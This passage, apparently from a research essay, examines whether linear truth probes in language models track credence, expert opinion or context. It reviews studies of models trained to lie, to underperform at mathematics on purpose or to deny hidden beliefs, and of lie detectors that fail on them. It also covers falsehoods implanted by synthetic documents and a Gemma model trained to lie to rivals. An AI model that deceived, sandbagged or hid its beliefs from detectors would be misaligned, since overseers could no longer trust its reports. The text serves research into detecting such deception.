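Changing the preceding text gives less clear results. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested four small models, including Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on hypotheses paired with one or more premises. Some pairs described a picture the model could not see. For example, the premise might be "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis "The children are wet." Others came from school science, such as a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, with the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter. Each prompt labeled the premises "correct" or "incorrect", and the probe estimated whether the hypothesis was true.

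A premise that has nothing to do with the hypothesis should not move the probe. Schouten and colleagues measured how far it did with the ratio

|P(hypothesis after an unrelated premise) − P(hypothesis alone)| / |P(hypothesis after the real premise) − P(hypothesis alone)|

If the real premise raises the output from 0.50 to 0.70 and an unrelated one raises it to 0.60, the ratio is 0.5, because the unrelated premise moved the output half as far. On the science questions, a logistic-regression probe for the 7-billion-parameter model had a ratio of 0.90 with unrelated premises and 1.04 with random characters, so the latter moved the output about as much as the real premise did. When the probe was trained on hypotheses that followed premises, instead of hypotheses alone, the ratios fell to 0.58 and 0.52, so irrelevant text still moved the output more than half as far as the real premise did. Neither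 view of credence predicts this effect, since irrelevant text changes neither the facts nor what a reliable source would say about them.

The labels on the premises make a more interesting test. A model could take them at face value, or it could rely on its own estimate of whether each premise is true. The probe trained with premises gave the following average outputs at its most accurate layer:

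| Hypotheses | Premises labelled correct | Premises labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Science, supported by the premises | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Science, contradicted by the premises | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Picture, supported by the premise | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Picture, contradicted by the premise | 0.10 | 0.19 |

We would expect the reverse. The model may well have learned in training that New York is in the northern hemisphere, so a label denying it should have little effect. The model has no information about the picture beyond the prompt, so the label should have a large effect there. Part of the picture result is reasonable, because a person who hears that "Four children are playing in some water" is incorrect may guess that there are three children, but an output of 0.81 still seems far too high.

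On the separate-variable view, the model's estimate for the shortest day should depend on its own estimates for the premises. On the identity view, a reliable source would ignore the false label. The large effect of the label on the science questions fits neither prediction well. It suggests that the probe measures something closer to what will count as correct in the rest of this particular text. Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the label's effect. In OLMo-7B, an open model, the later layers of the tuned version followed the labels more closely than those of the base version did.

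In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations at a premise's label away from "true" along the probe's direction, then applied the same probe to the hypothesis. The probe gave supported hypotheses a lower probability of being true, by up to about ten percentage points, and contradicted ones a higher probability. So the model uses the premise's position along this direction when it places the hypothesis. This should happen whether the model reasons from its own estimates of truth or keeps track of which claims have been accepted so far in the text.

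### Conversations that reverse a truth direction

A whole conversation can change how answers score on a truth direction more than a single premise can. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a truth direction in the 27-billion-parameter, post-trained version of Google's Gemma 3. They used yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and recorded the activations at the answer. The direction cleanly separated right answers from wrong ones. But when they preceded the questions with a short exchange setting up an "opposite day", with two examples of reversed answers, wrong answers scored as more factual than right ones.

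Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction had tracked which answer was appropriate rather than which was true, so they added opposite-day questions to the probe's training data. This gave a direction that worked with or without the opposite-day exchange. They then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Answers to basic science questions stayed in roughly the same place along the direction, but answers to questions about the conversation's topic reversed, with the factual answer scoring as less factual than the alternative. The same happened when Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation about consciousness.

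A chatbot's claim to be a god is poor evidence that it is one, so the claim should hardly change an estimate of the facts or of what a reliable source would answer. The reversal makes sense if the direction tracks what the character now speaking would accept as true. Such a character can believe it is a god and still know that sound does not travel through a vacuum, which would explain why the results on the science questions held steady. A story explicitly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect, perhaps because it did not give the model a role to play.

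These results count against reading a truth probe's output as the model's credence across all contexts. They count less against the separate-variable view, because the experiment tracks one direction at a time, and another direction could give a more stable estimate. Retraining with opposite-day questions had already recovered one direction that a naive probe missed. The meaning of some questions may also change during the conversation. The answer to "Do you experience qualia?" depends on who "you" refers to, and "yes" could be right if that is now a conscious character. A change in who "you" refers to would not explain a reversal on whether chakras have spiritual power.

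### Whether a false statement in a role is a lie

The same ambiguity affects research on lying. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that researchers often establish what a model believes in one context and assume that it believes the same in another. If the model then says something different, the researchers call it a lie. Smith and colleagues argue that the second context may have changed what the model takes to be true.

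In their main example, they use a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it is Qwen, a Chinese model. Gemini then says it is Qwen, and they found it very hard to make it say otherwise without strong counter-evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks. A prompt to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they think the original prompt changed Gemini's beliefs about its identity rather than just giving it an instruction to follow. They contrast this with prompts from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty. In one, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave false reassurance and narrated its own rigid posture and rush of adrenaline, as in fiction. When told to stop role-playing after prompts of this kind, models almost always gave their real identity again.

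Persistence is imperfect evidence of belief, since a committed actor also stays in character. A simpler reason to take the Qwen example seriously is that a system prompt normally comes from someone who knows which model they are running. A model with no other clue would be right to raise its credence that it is Qwen, and a reliable source with the same information would say "Qwen" too. The statement therefore need not be a lie on either the separate-variable view or the identity view. The secret agent example raises the same problem for both views, because either the facts in the story or the facts outside it could be the ones that count.

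Smith and colleagues note that a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly after a trigger might represent its answer as false, or might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. Some of the prompts with Bob ask "Does Bob think that" a certain city is the capital. When a model answers yes because Bob always picks the largest city, its answer is correct. The probes that recovered the real capital in those contexts were useful, but they did not detect a lie.

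### Models trained to lie

To test lie detectors properly, researchers need models that demonstrably believe the opposite of what they say. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they trained 13 new models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. All 13 write out their reasoning before answering.

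One model treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Others invent academic citations or deliberately underperform at mathematics, and deny it. The researchers made each model by describing the behaviour in a system prompt, collecting the base model's responses, having another model tidy them, and then fine-tuning on the responses without the prompt. To check for belief, they discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it and set new tasks that called for the belief without asking about it. For example, when asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, the model that takes users to be women writes "contente", the feminine form. The older Qwen models with a secret about gender acted on it in 60% of such tasks, and the newer ones in 78%. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

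For comparison, Cooney and colleagues prompted 31 ordinary models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia that they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They tested four detectors. The first was a probe trained on activations from models given honest and deceptive instructions. The second was a probe applied to the model's activations as it answered the question "did you lie?" The third was a classifier that used the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The fourth was a separate language model that read the model's reasoning and answer. All four did better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's accuracy and an index of the models' capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two orders always matched.

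The detectors did much worse on the models trained to lie. The table gives median scores, and the comparison columns cover prompted lies from the same Qwen models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing gets 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
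|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The language model that reads the reasoning still scored 0.82. That figure overstates its ability, because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

Training is not the only cause of the drop. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, which the researchers set so that about 1% of ordinary answers would count as lies. The first probe's AUROC of 0.75 shows that it still ranked many lies above honest answers, so its near-chance accuracy comes partly from a threshold that no longer fits. Denying a hidden habit is also a different kind of lie from giving a wrong answer to a trivia question. When Cooney and colleagues produced the secrets about gender with a prompt instead of training,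 the first probe and the unrelated questions still did badly. Only the "did you lie?" probe did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its decline after fine-tuning is the best evidence that fine-tuning itself makes lies harder to detect.

These detectors look for signs of dishonesty rather than for the belief the model is hiding, so neither view of credence predicts that they will succeed. The translations are more informative about the two views. A single piece of information, that the user is a woman, guides the French grammar even though the model denies having it when asked directly. An estimate would work this way on the separate-variable view. The source is harder to explain on the identity view, since no author of any text knows who is typing. However, these models often write "the user is female" in their reasoning, so the estimate could be in text that the model rereads rather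 than in a lasting internal state. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

### Documents that assert a falsehood

Researchers can also try to change what a model believes, rather than train it to deny the belief. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they train the model on thousands of machine-written articles, textbook passages and papers that treat a falsehood as fact. Most experiments in *Believe It or Not* trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents per falsehood, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. The falsehoods ranged from plausible recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to the "egregious" claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

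The researchers then trained ordinary truth probes on the altered model, using unrelated general knowledge. A falsehood counted as implanted only if the probe labelled it true and the real fact false. By this standard, most falsehoods were implanted, but the most egregious were not.

Both views predict this. The identity view predicts it because thousands of documents in the style of good sources change what a good source would say. The separate-variable view predicts it because the documents are evidence, and the model revises its estimate of what is true. Both can also explain why the model's belief about gravity resisted change, since the inverse square law helps predict much other text about orbits and satellites.

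More surprisingly, a persuasive system prompt also changed the probe's readings. Models with such a prompt often gave up the falsehood when someone argued with them or told them to use common sense, whereas models trained on documents mostly kept it. An ordinary truth probe can therefore classify a claim as true even though the model will abandon it under mild pressure. Like the results of Lampinen and colleagues, this suggests that such probes partly detect what is true within the current context.

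In a stricter test, researchers looked for any detectable difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and also used 20 facts that it already knew. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. The probe still classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. It failed on all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and on three of the five about plausible earlier events.

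The researchers warn against concluding that the model still represents the truth about the rest, which would be evidence of a separate estimate of truth that the documents had failed to overwrite. Their probe responded partly to how "normal" a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. The implanted true facts control for some such differences, but perhaps not for this one.

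Behaviour under different prompts gives the identity view some support. The model taught the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. These answers should agree if the model relied on one estimate, but they can differ if it predicts what different sources would say, with the physics solution following the synthetic textbooks and the critical review following the older ones. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on synthetic documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F, noted in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. That model did distinguish what people usually say from what it asserted, although the synthetic documents could have taught it to dismiss the usual advice.

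On both views, labeling the documents as false or fictional should weaken these effects. A reliable source would not assert claims that are labeled false, and a reader estimating the facts would not treat the documents as evidence. The label could still fail because the training loss rewards the model for predicting the body of each document, which repeats the falsehood regardless of the label.

### A tag that makes any statement count as true

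A model can learn to treat statements marked as facts in its prompt as true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of different falsehoods. Each document followed a tag marked "facts", which contained the falsehood that the document assumed. They then placed new falsehoods in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot. They call the share of responses that act on the falsehood without citing the prompt the "belief rate". On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 falsehoods and 0.86 after 10,000.

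The researchers also examined the model's activations, because its behaviour alone would not show whether it had merely learned to respond as if the falsehoods were true. They used a "Jacobian lens", which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they make the model more likely to produce, and measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. These words were prominent when the original model processed a falsehood from the tag. In the newly trained model, they appeared about as weakly as they did for true facts. When the newly trained model processed false statements in its prompt outside the tag, the words appeared more strongly, though less strongly than in the original model.

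So whether the activations mark a statement as false depends on the tag around it. The identity view explains this easily, because every training document agreed with its tag, which made the tag the most reliable source the model had seen. On the separate-variable view, the model may have learned to treat the tag as excellent evidence about the world. Repeating the experiment with Alice and Bob could help distinguish these views if a probe were trained for the real fact while the tag contradicts it. The probe is needed because the model may still represent the real fact even when words like "false" are absent.

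The new beliefs also appear shallower than those from documents about a single falsehood. The model gave them up more readily when users pushed back, and it often said that claims about events after its training data came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger made this less common with reinforcement learning, but caution that doing so trained the model directly against one of their measures of belief.

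On another test, the single model could still mostly distinguish real things from invented ones such as Hogwarts, while models trained on documents about one falsehood largely lost this ability. Document training can evidently change more than the model's estimate of the targeted claim. A probe may classify an implanted falsehood as true partly because the model has become more likely to treat anything described in a text as real, although this would not explain why the probe also classifies the original fact as false.

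## What decorrelation experiments can establish under each view

Decorrelation experiments change only the statements being tested, whereas experiments with tags and synthetic documents change what a model's sources say about a claim. A decorrelation experiment succeeds if the probe tracks truth where truth and text likelihood diverge, and fails if it tracks likelihood. A truth probe could be reading any of five quantities, and what the result implies depends on which one it reads.

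| What the probe might be reading | What a success implies | What a failure implies |
|---|---|---|
| Text likelihood | The probe is reading something else, at least in part | Possible |
| What most people would say | Possible, unless the test includes statements that most people get wrong | Possible, if the likely falsehoods are popular beliefs |
| What an expert would say | Possible | Unlikely for this probe, unless the model is mistaken about what experts say |
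| What an ideal source would say | Possible | Unlikely for this probe, unless the model expects the ideal source to repeat the falsehood |
| A separate estimate of how things are | Possible | Unlikely for this probe, unless the model's estimate is wrong |

A successful decorrelation experiment rules out only text likelihood as an explanation. The result is consistent with the identity view, because a reliable source would say that Beijing is not in Peru. It is also consistent with the no-belief view, because a state can track the truth without being a belief. In a 2024 exchange, a researcher who had compared many probes agreed with a co-creator of the negated statements about cities that negated data could separate truth from likelihood, but not from what humans think.

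A failure is even less informative, because the model may contain a quantity the probe missed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows this with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, which it should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. With rivals, they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to 1.

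Reinforcement learning produced versions of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, that lied to every rival. At the last layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, while a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained the true bit, although the first score alone could suggest that the model had hidden or lost it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels.

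### Labels and expert opinion

The four candidates that remain after a successful decorrelation experiment are hard to tell apart because of how researchers label statements. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a statement is suitable only if the model could know whether it is true and researchers can label it without doubt. This excludes claims such as "France is hexagonal" or predictions about the effect of a higher minimum wage. Reliable people agree on the other statements, so truth and expert opinion coincide throughout the labelled set.

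If the labels contain mistakes, a probe for expert opinion will look better than a probe for truth. Suppose the labels for 1,000 statements come from reference works that are wrong about 20 of them. A perfect truth probe would match 980 labels, while a perfect probe for what the reference works say would match all 1,000.

Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe could pick up on such data, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks", "accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by person X". Better test statements can eliminate some of these, but different properties require different statements. A test on misconceptions can expose a probe for "true or commonly believed", because that property differs from truth only for popular falsehoods. The same test can't expose a probe for "true and commonly believed", which would correctly reject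 every misconception. That probe would fail only on facts that few people believe, so the test needs to include some.

Researchers can find surprising truths and popular falsehoods because experts know what the public gets wrong. They cannot use the same method to separate truth from expert opinion. That would require statements that experts reject but researchers can confidently label true, and researchers rarely know better than the experts.

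### Why logical consistency does not help

Contrast-consistent search needs no labels during training, so it might seem to avoid this problem. It relies instead on the rule that credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1. However, for any claim x and any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1

because "not-x or not-P" is the negation of "x and P". Let P be "commonly believed", and suppose a surprising claim is very probably true but has only a 0.1 probability of being both true and commonly believed. A probe could output 0.1 for the claim and 0.9 for its negation. It would be perfectly consistent and would label the claim false.

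This probe has to give a statement and its negation different scores that add up to 1. A probe that measured "true and commonly believed" would fail this requirement, because few people have an opinion on an obscure fact or its negation, so both would score near 0. Consistency therefore excludes some properties, as Levinstein and Herrmann accept. But it doesn't exclude the opinion of a consistent speaker who has a view on every question, because such a speaker accepts exactly one statement from each pair.

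Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a more general result. For a question with the answers "yes" and "no", contrast-consistent search minimises

[p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's outputs for the two versions. Take any property of the questions, such as having an even number of letters. Let the probe output 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" when a question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value.

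A second theorem shows that any probe can be changed to sort the questions into any other two groups without changing its loss, provided that the loss treats high and low outputs symmetrically. For each question that the original probe would put in the other group, the construction replaces each of the probe's two outputs with 1 minus that output. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, so their sum is still 0.1 away from 1.

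These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A real probe is limited to what it can compute from the activations, which may represent truth more prominently than the number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues tested what the method finds in practice, mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave it film reviews and looked for a probe that distinguished positive reviews from negative ones. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes had learned which word was added.

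In a more realistic version, each prompt included an opinion of the review from a character called Alice, chosen at random to be positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion and did badly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes might only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. That explanation works less well for another experiment, in which the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She sorted them correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt left out her answer for the final text, yet when that text was about a company, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer she would have given. Two other methods that use no labels remained accurate.

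A method that looks only for consistency can find what a particular unreliable speaker would say. Later methods have a similar weakness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several on statements about politics. Most detected a statement's political leaning, although the prompt asked whether it was true. They also combined the consistency loss with training on easy, labelled comparisons between numbers, which sometimes helped, but no method was reliable.

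Comparing two models adds little protection if they make the same consistent mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both statements, the contradiction reveals a shared error even to someone who cannot compare numbers. If both accept only the false one, their answers look like correct answers. The study tested 15 open models, using both their answers and truth probes. Contradictions revealed between 5% and 77% of the false claims that a pair of probes both accepted, and the rest were consistent mistakes. Choosing models from different developers reduced the correlation between their errors but had little effect on how often they accepted the same falsehood.

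### Reporting the facts or simulating a person

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a similar ambiguity for a system that predicts video instead of text. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera would show after each possible plan. Some plans involve tampering with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict this video correctly, the AI must somehow represent the tampering.

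The researchers then add a "reporter", a component trained to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, using the predictor's internal calculations. People provide the correct answers in cases simple enough for them to understand. Two different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's own estimate of what happened into an answer, while a *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from the video. Their answers differ only when a plan is clever enough to fool people, and no training example covers such a case. If the people who provide answers sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

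A truth probe is a very simple reporter. It would be a direct translator if it read a separate estimate of how things are, and a human simulator if it read what people would say. However, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor has its own estimate of the facts. On the identity view, a text predictor has no such estimate beyond its predictions about sources.

Text also makes the human simulator easier to find. A video predictor may have no reason to compute what an onlooker would believe, so the reporter would have to compute it, which is far beyond a linear probe. A text predictor constantly has to compute what people would say, so that information could already be there for a linear probe to find.

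Collin Burns, who led the work on contrast-consistent search, suggested in 2022 that this problem might be manageable. According to Farquhar and colleagues, he replied that a model would have only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and identify the one that represents the model's knowledge. Choosing from a short list takes little information. Three yes-or-no observations can single out one of eight candidates, and ten can single out one of 1,024.

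Very hard questions could provide such an observation. If no human can answer a question, a feature for what humans would say should favour neither answer, while the estimate of a model that knows more could strongly favour one. Contrast-consistent search would need changes before it could make this comparison. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 can reduce its loss by outputting 0.99 and 0.01 instead. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty, whatever the model's confidence.

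Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Predicting text from the internet requires some idea of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and a model could have a feature for each. Nobody has counted these features, so the question is open. The test with hard questions would eliminate groups of ordinary people, however many there were, but not an ideal source, whose answers to hard questions would be as confident as the model's own estimates.

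### The model's own verdict

Most decorrelation experiments do not control for the answer the model itself would give. If asked whether a statement was true, the model would give "yes" some probability, and a probe on the statement might be reading an early stage of that answer. This probability is a source-conditional likelihood, where the source is whatever speaker the model is about to answer as. A probe that tracked it would pass the tests with negation, because a capable model would give "yes" a high probability for "The city of Beijing is not in Peru", even though people rarely write that sentence.

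To separate truth from the model's verdict, researchers need cases in which the verdict is wrong. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected such cases from four post-trained models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered each question, either a mathematics problem or a question about actors, eight times. Lu chose one right and one wrong answer to each question and asked the model to judge whether each was correct. The analysis kept only questions on which the model gave both verdicts with fairly high confidence. The activations came from the end of each answer, before the request for a verdict.

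Lu then compared right answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu trained mass-mean probes on one subject, using only labels of which answers were correct, and tested them on the other. A probe for correctness should score the right answers higher, but in all eight comparisons the probes tended to score the wrong answers higher, with an AUROC for this reversed ranking between 0.57 and 0.87. In a related analysis, the pattern remained after controlling for the likelihood and length of the answers.

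This can happen even when no label includes the verdict. Suppose, for example, that correctness moves an activation by 1 along one axis, and endorsement moves it by 2 along another. A right and endorsed answer is at (1, 2), and a wrong and rejected one is at (−1, −2). Subtracting the second from the first gives the probe direction (2, 4). Along this direction, a right but rejected answer, at (1, −2), scores 2 − 8 = −6, and a wrong but endorsed answer, at (−1, 2), scores +6. Most answers are either right and endorsed or wrong and rejected, so the probe would look accurate until someone tested the exceptions.

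This result is compatible with the separate-variable view. If a model is confident that a right answer is wrong, its estimate of the facts is presumably wrong too, and the output of a probe for that estimate should match the model's verdict rather than the truth. The result undermines the idea that an accurate probe detects the facts independently of the model's opinion. It cannot show whether that opinion is an estimate of the facts or a prediction of what the assistant will say. *Not One Belief* (2026) leaves the same question open. In dialogues with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a fixed probe's output moved with the answer the model kept.

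An experiment can separate an estimate from a verdict only if the model's answer differs from what it has worked out, as in the models with Alice and Bob and the game with allies and rivals. In the game, the probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the bit while the model was lying about it, so the probe was not detecting the answer the model was about to give. It could still have been detecting the answer the model would have given to an ally.

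### Chances and facts that no author knew

A prompt can describe a situation in which the right credence is neither 0 nor 1. Suppose it says that an urn contains 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, and that someone has drawn a ball without looking. The credence that the ball is red should be 0.70. An expert who had to answer yes or no would always say yes, so a good predictor would give "yes" a probability close to 1. Researchers could vary the number of red balls from 10 to 90 out of 100 and check whether a state in the model rises steadily or jumps at 50. A steady rise would distinguish the state from a prediction of the yes-or-no answer.

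The prompt could also add a witness who identifies colours correctly 60% of the time and says that the ball is blue. The credence that it is red should then be

(0.70 × 0.40) / (0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.61

The only speaker in the text has said that the ball is blue, but red is still more likely. A state that fell to 0.61 would reflect the combined evidence rather than just the last assertion. A probe trained on clear truths and falsehoods may not place 0.61 midway between 0.52 and 0.70, so researchers would have to calibrate it on some urns and test it on others. Even then, the result would not count against one version of the identity view, because an expert asked for a probability would also say 61%.

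Another approach is to use facts that nobody knew when the model was trained. In one version of the game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the prompt never states the bit but gives enough information to work it out. For example, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. The numbers are random, so no author had ever asserted the answer. In a version of Gemma-2-9B instructed to lie to rivals, a probe could not find the bit in the first 16 layers but recovered it perfectly in later ones. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could recover it by layer 4. The model therefore seems to have worked the answer out. Memory of what some author said can't explain this result, though any careful reader of the prompt would reach the same answer.

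Facts that contradicted the expert opinion of their time would make a stronger test. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1910, when most geologists did not think the continents had drifted apart, and look for a state that favoured continental drift. Later evidence settled the question, so they could label the claim as true. If the state reliably matched the correct answers to many such questions, it would be tracking something other than the expert opinion in the training text. A failure would mean little, since the evidence available in 1910 may not have justified the right answer.

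In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that no human had proved, and some of the results went against what most experts had expected. No author in the training text had established these theorems, so a system cannot have found them by predicting what an actual author would assert. This is a serious problem for an identity view that defines reliable sources as actual authors and applies that definition to these systems. The view would have to appeal instead to a hypothetical mathematician who could find the proof.

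The proofs provide less evidence about predictors, because developers train these systems with reinforcement learning as well as text prediction, and reinforcement learning can reward correct solutions directly. Even for these systems, a proof does not show that the system had a high credence in the theorem beforehand. It could have tried many arguments and kept one that passed a check, in which case the standard of correctness came from the check.

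The theorems could still be useful as test statements for older base models. The theorems have reliable labels, and the models' training text contains only experts' expectations about them, which were sometimes wrong. But a base model would probably fail, because it can do very little computation on a difficult theorem while reading a sentence.

### One state and many speakers

Interventions can test whether a model uses a single estimate to predict what many speakers will say. In the earlier example, raising a shared estimate should raise the prediction for a reliable source and lower the one for a liar. But a direction that reveals a state well may not change the predictions when activations are shifted along it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tested this on a lying version of Gemma trained by reinforcement learning. Shifting activations along the direction that best revealed the secret bit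 made the model tell the truth in at most 2 of 1,000 cases, even when the shifts were larger than a typical activation. In the version instructed to lie, a direction that revealed the bit less well had more influence on the answers at the layer tested.

Those interventions added the same shift in every conversation, so their effects could have come from either a change to the model's information or a general push towards one answer. A better test would raise the estimate in some conversations and lower it in others, then check whether the predictions for each speaker moved in the appropriate direction.

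*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested whether changing the speaker also changed the model's internal state. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, then probed it on false statements that each figure would have believed, for example that light travels through an invisible "aether". On a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1, the training raised the score of these statements by only 0.05, to 0.43.

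The small change suggests that the probe mostly did not measure what the current speaker would say. But the statements must already have scored about 0.38 before the training, well above ordinary falsehoods, perhaps because they sound more plausible or because the model learned from older texts that assert them. The probe could have been measuring a mixture of truth and how often people have asserted a claim, or the model could have been less certain that these claims were false.

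Researchers could also build a test from the earlier case of measurements that contradict every textbook. A prompt might explain that a misprint doubled the length of a river in one atlas and every later atlas copied it. The model should predict that the atlases will give the misprinted length and that a surveyor who measured the river will give the correct one. If altering one state changed the predictions for the surveyor and for a boat captain planning a journey, but not for the atlases, that state would not be a prediction of what reference works say. If the state affected predictions about many different speakers and events, it would be less plausible that the model had stored a separate answer for each.

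### Disputes that no result would settle

A model's prediction of what an ideal source would say should equal its own estimate of the facts in every prompt and after every intervention, as with the doctor and the infallible oracle. No measurement of this shared value can therefore show whether it represents what the model takes to be true or what the model expects an ideal source to say.

Researchers could still test whether the model represents a source by removing information about who is speaking from the activations and checking whether the state continues to guide predictions about events. If it does, describing the state as a prediction about a speaker would not help explain how the network works. One could keep the description anyway, because an ideal source would still agree.

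The no-belief view does not depend on these results either. Even if a state in a base model combined evidence correctly and guided the model's predictions for a hundred speakers, Hofweber and colleagues could still say that the state's function is to match text, and Shanahan could reply that the model is passive.

For some claims, people also disagree about what would count as success. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, and wanted the value judgements to get intermediate scores. Many methods were as confident about the politics as about the mathematics, and one ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers correct. People who think value judgements are neither true nor false will regard this as a plain error. Those who think such judgements can be true will want to know whether the method found moral truth or only a group's opinion,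 and no labels that both sides accept could answer that.
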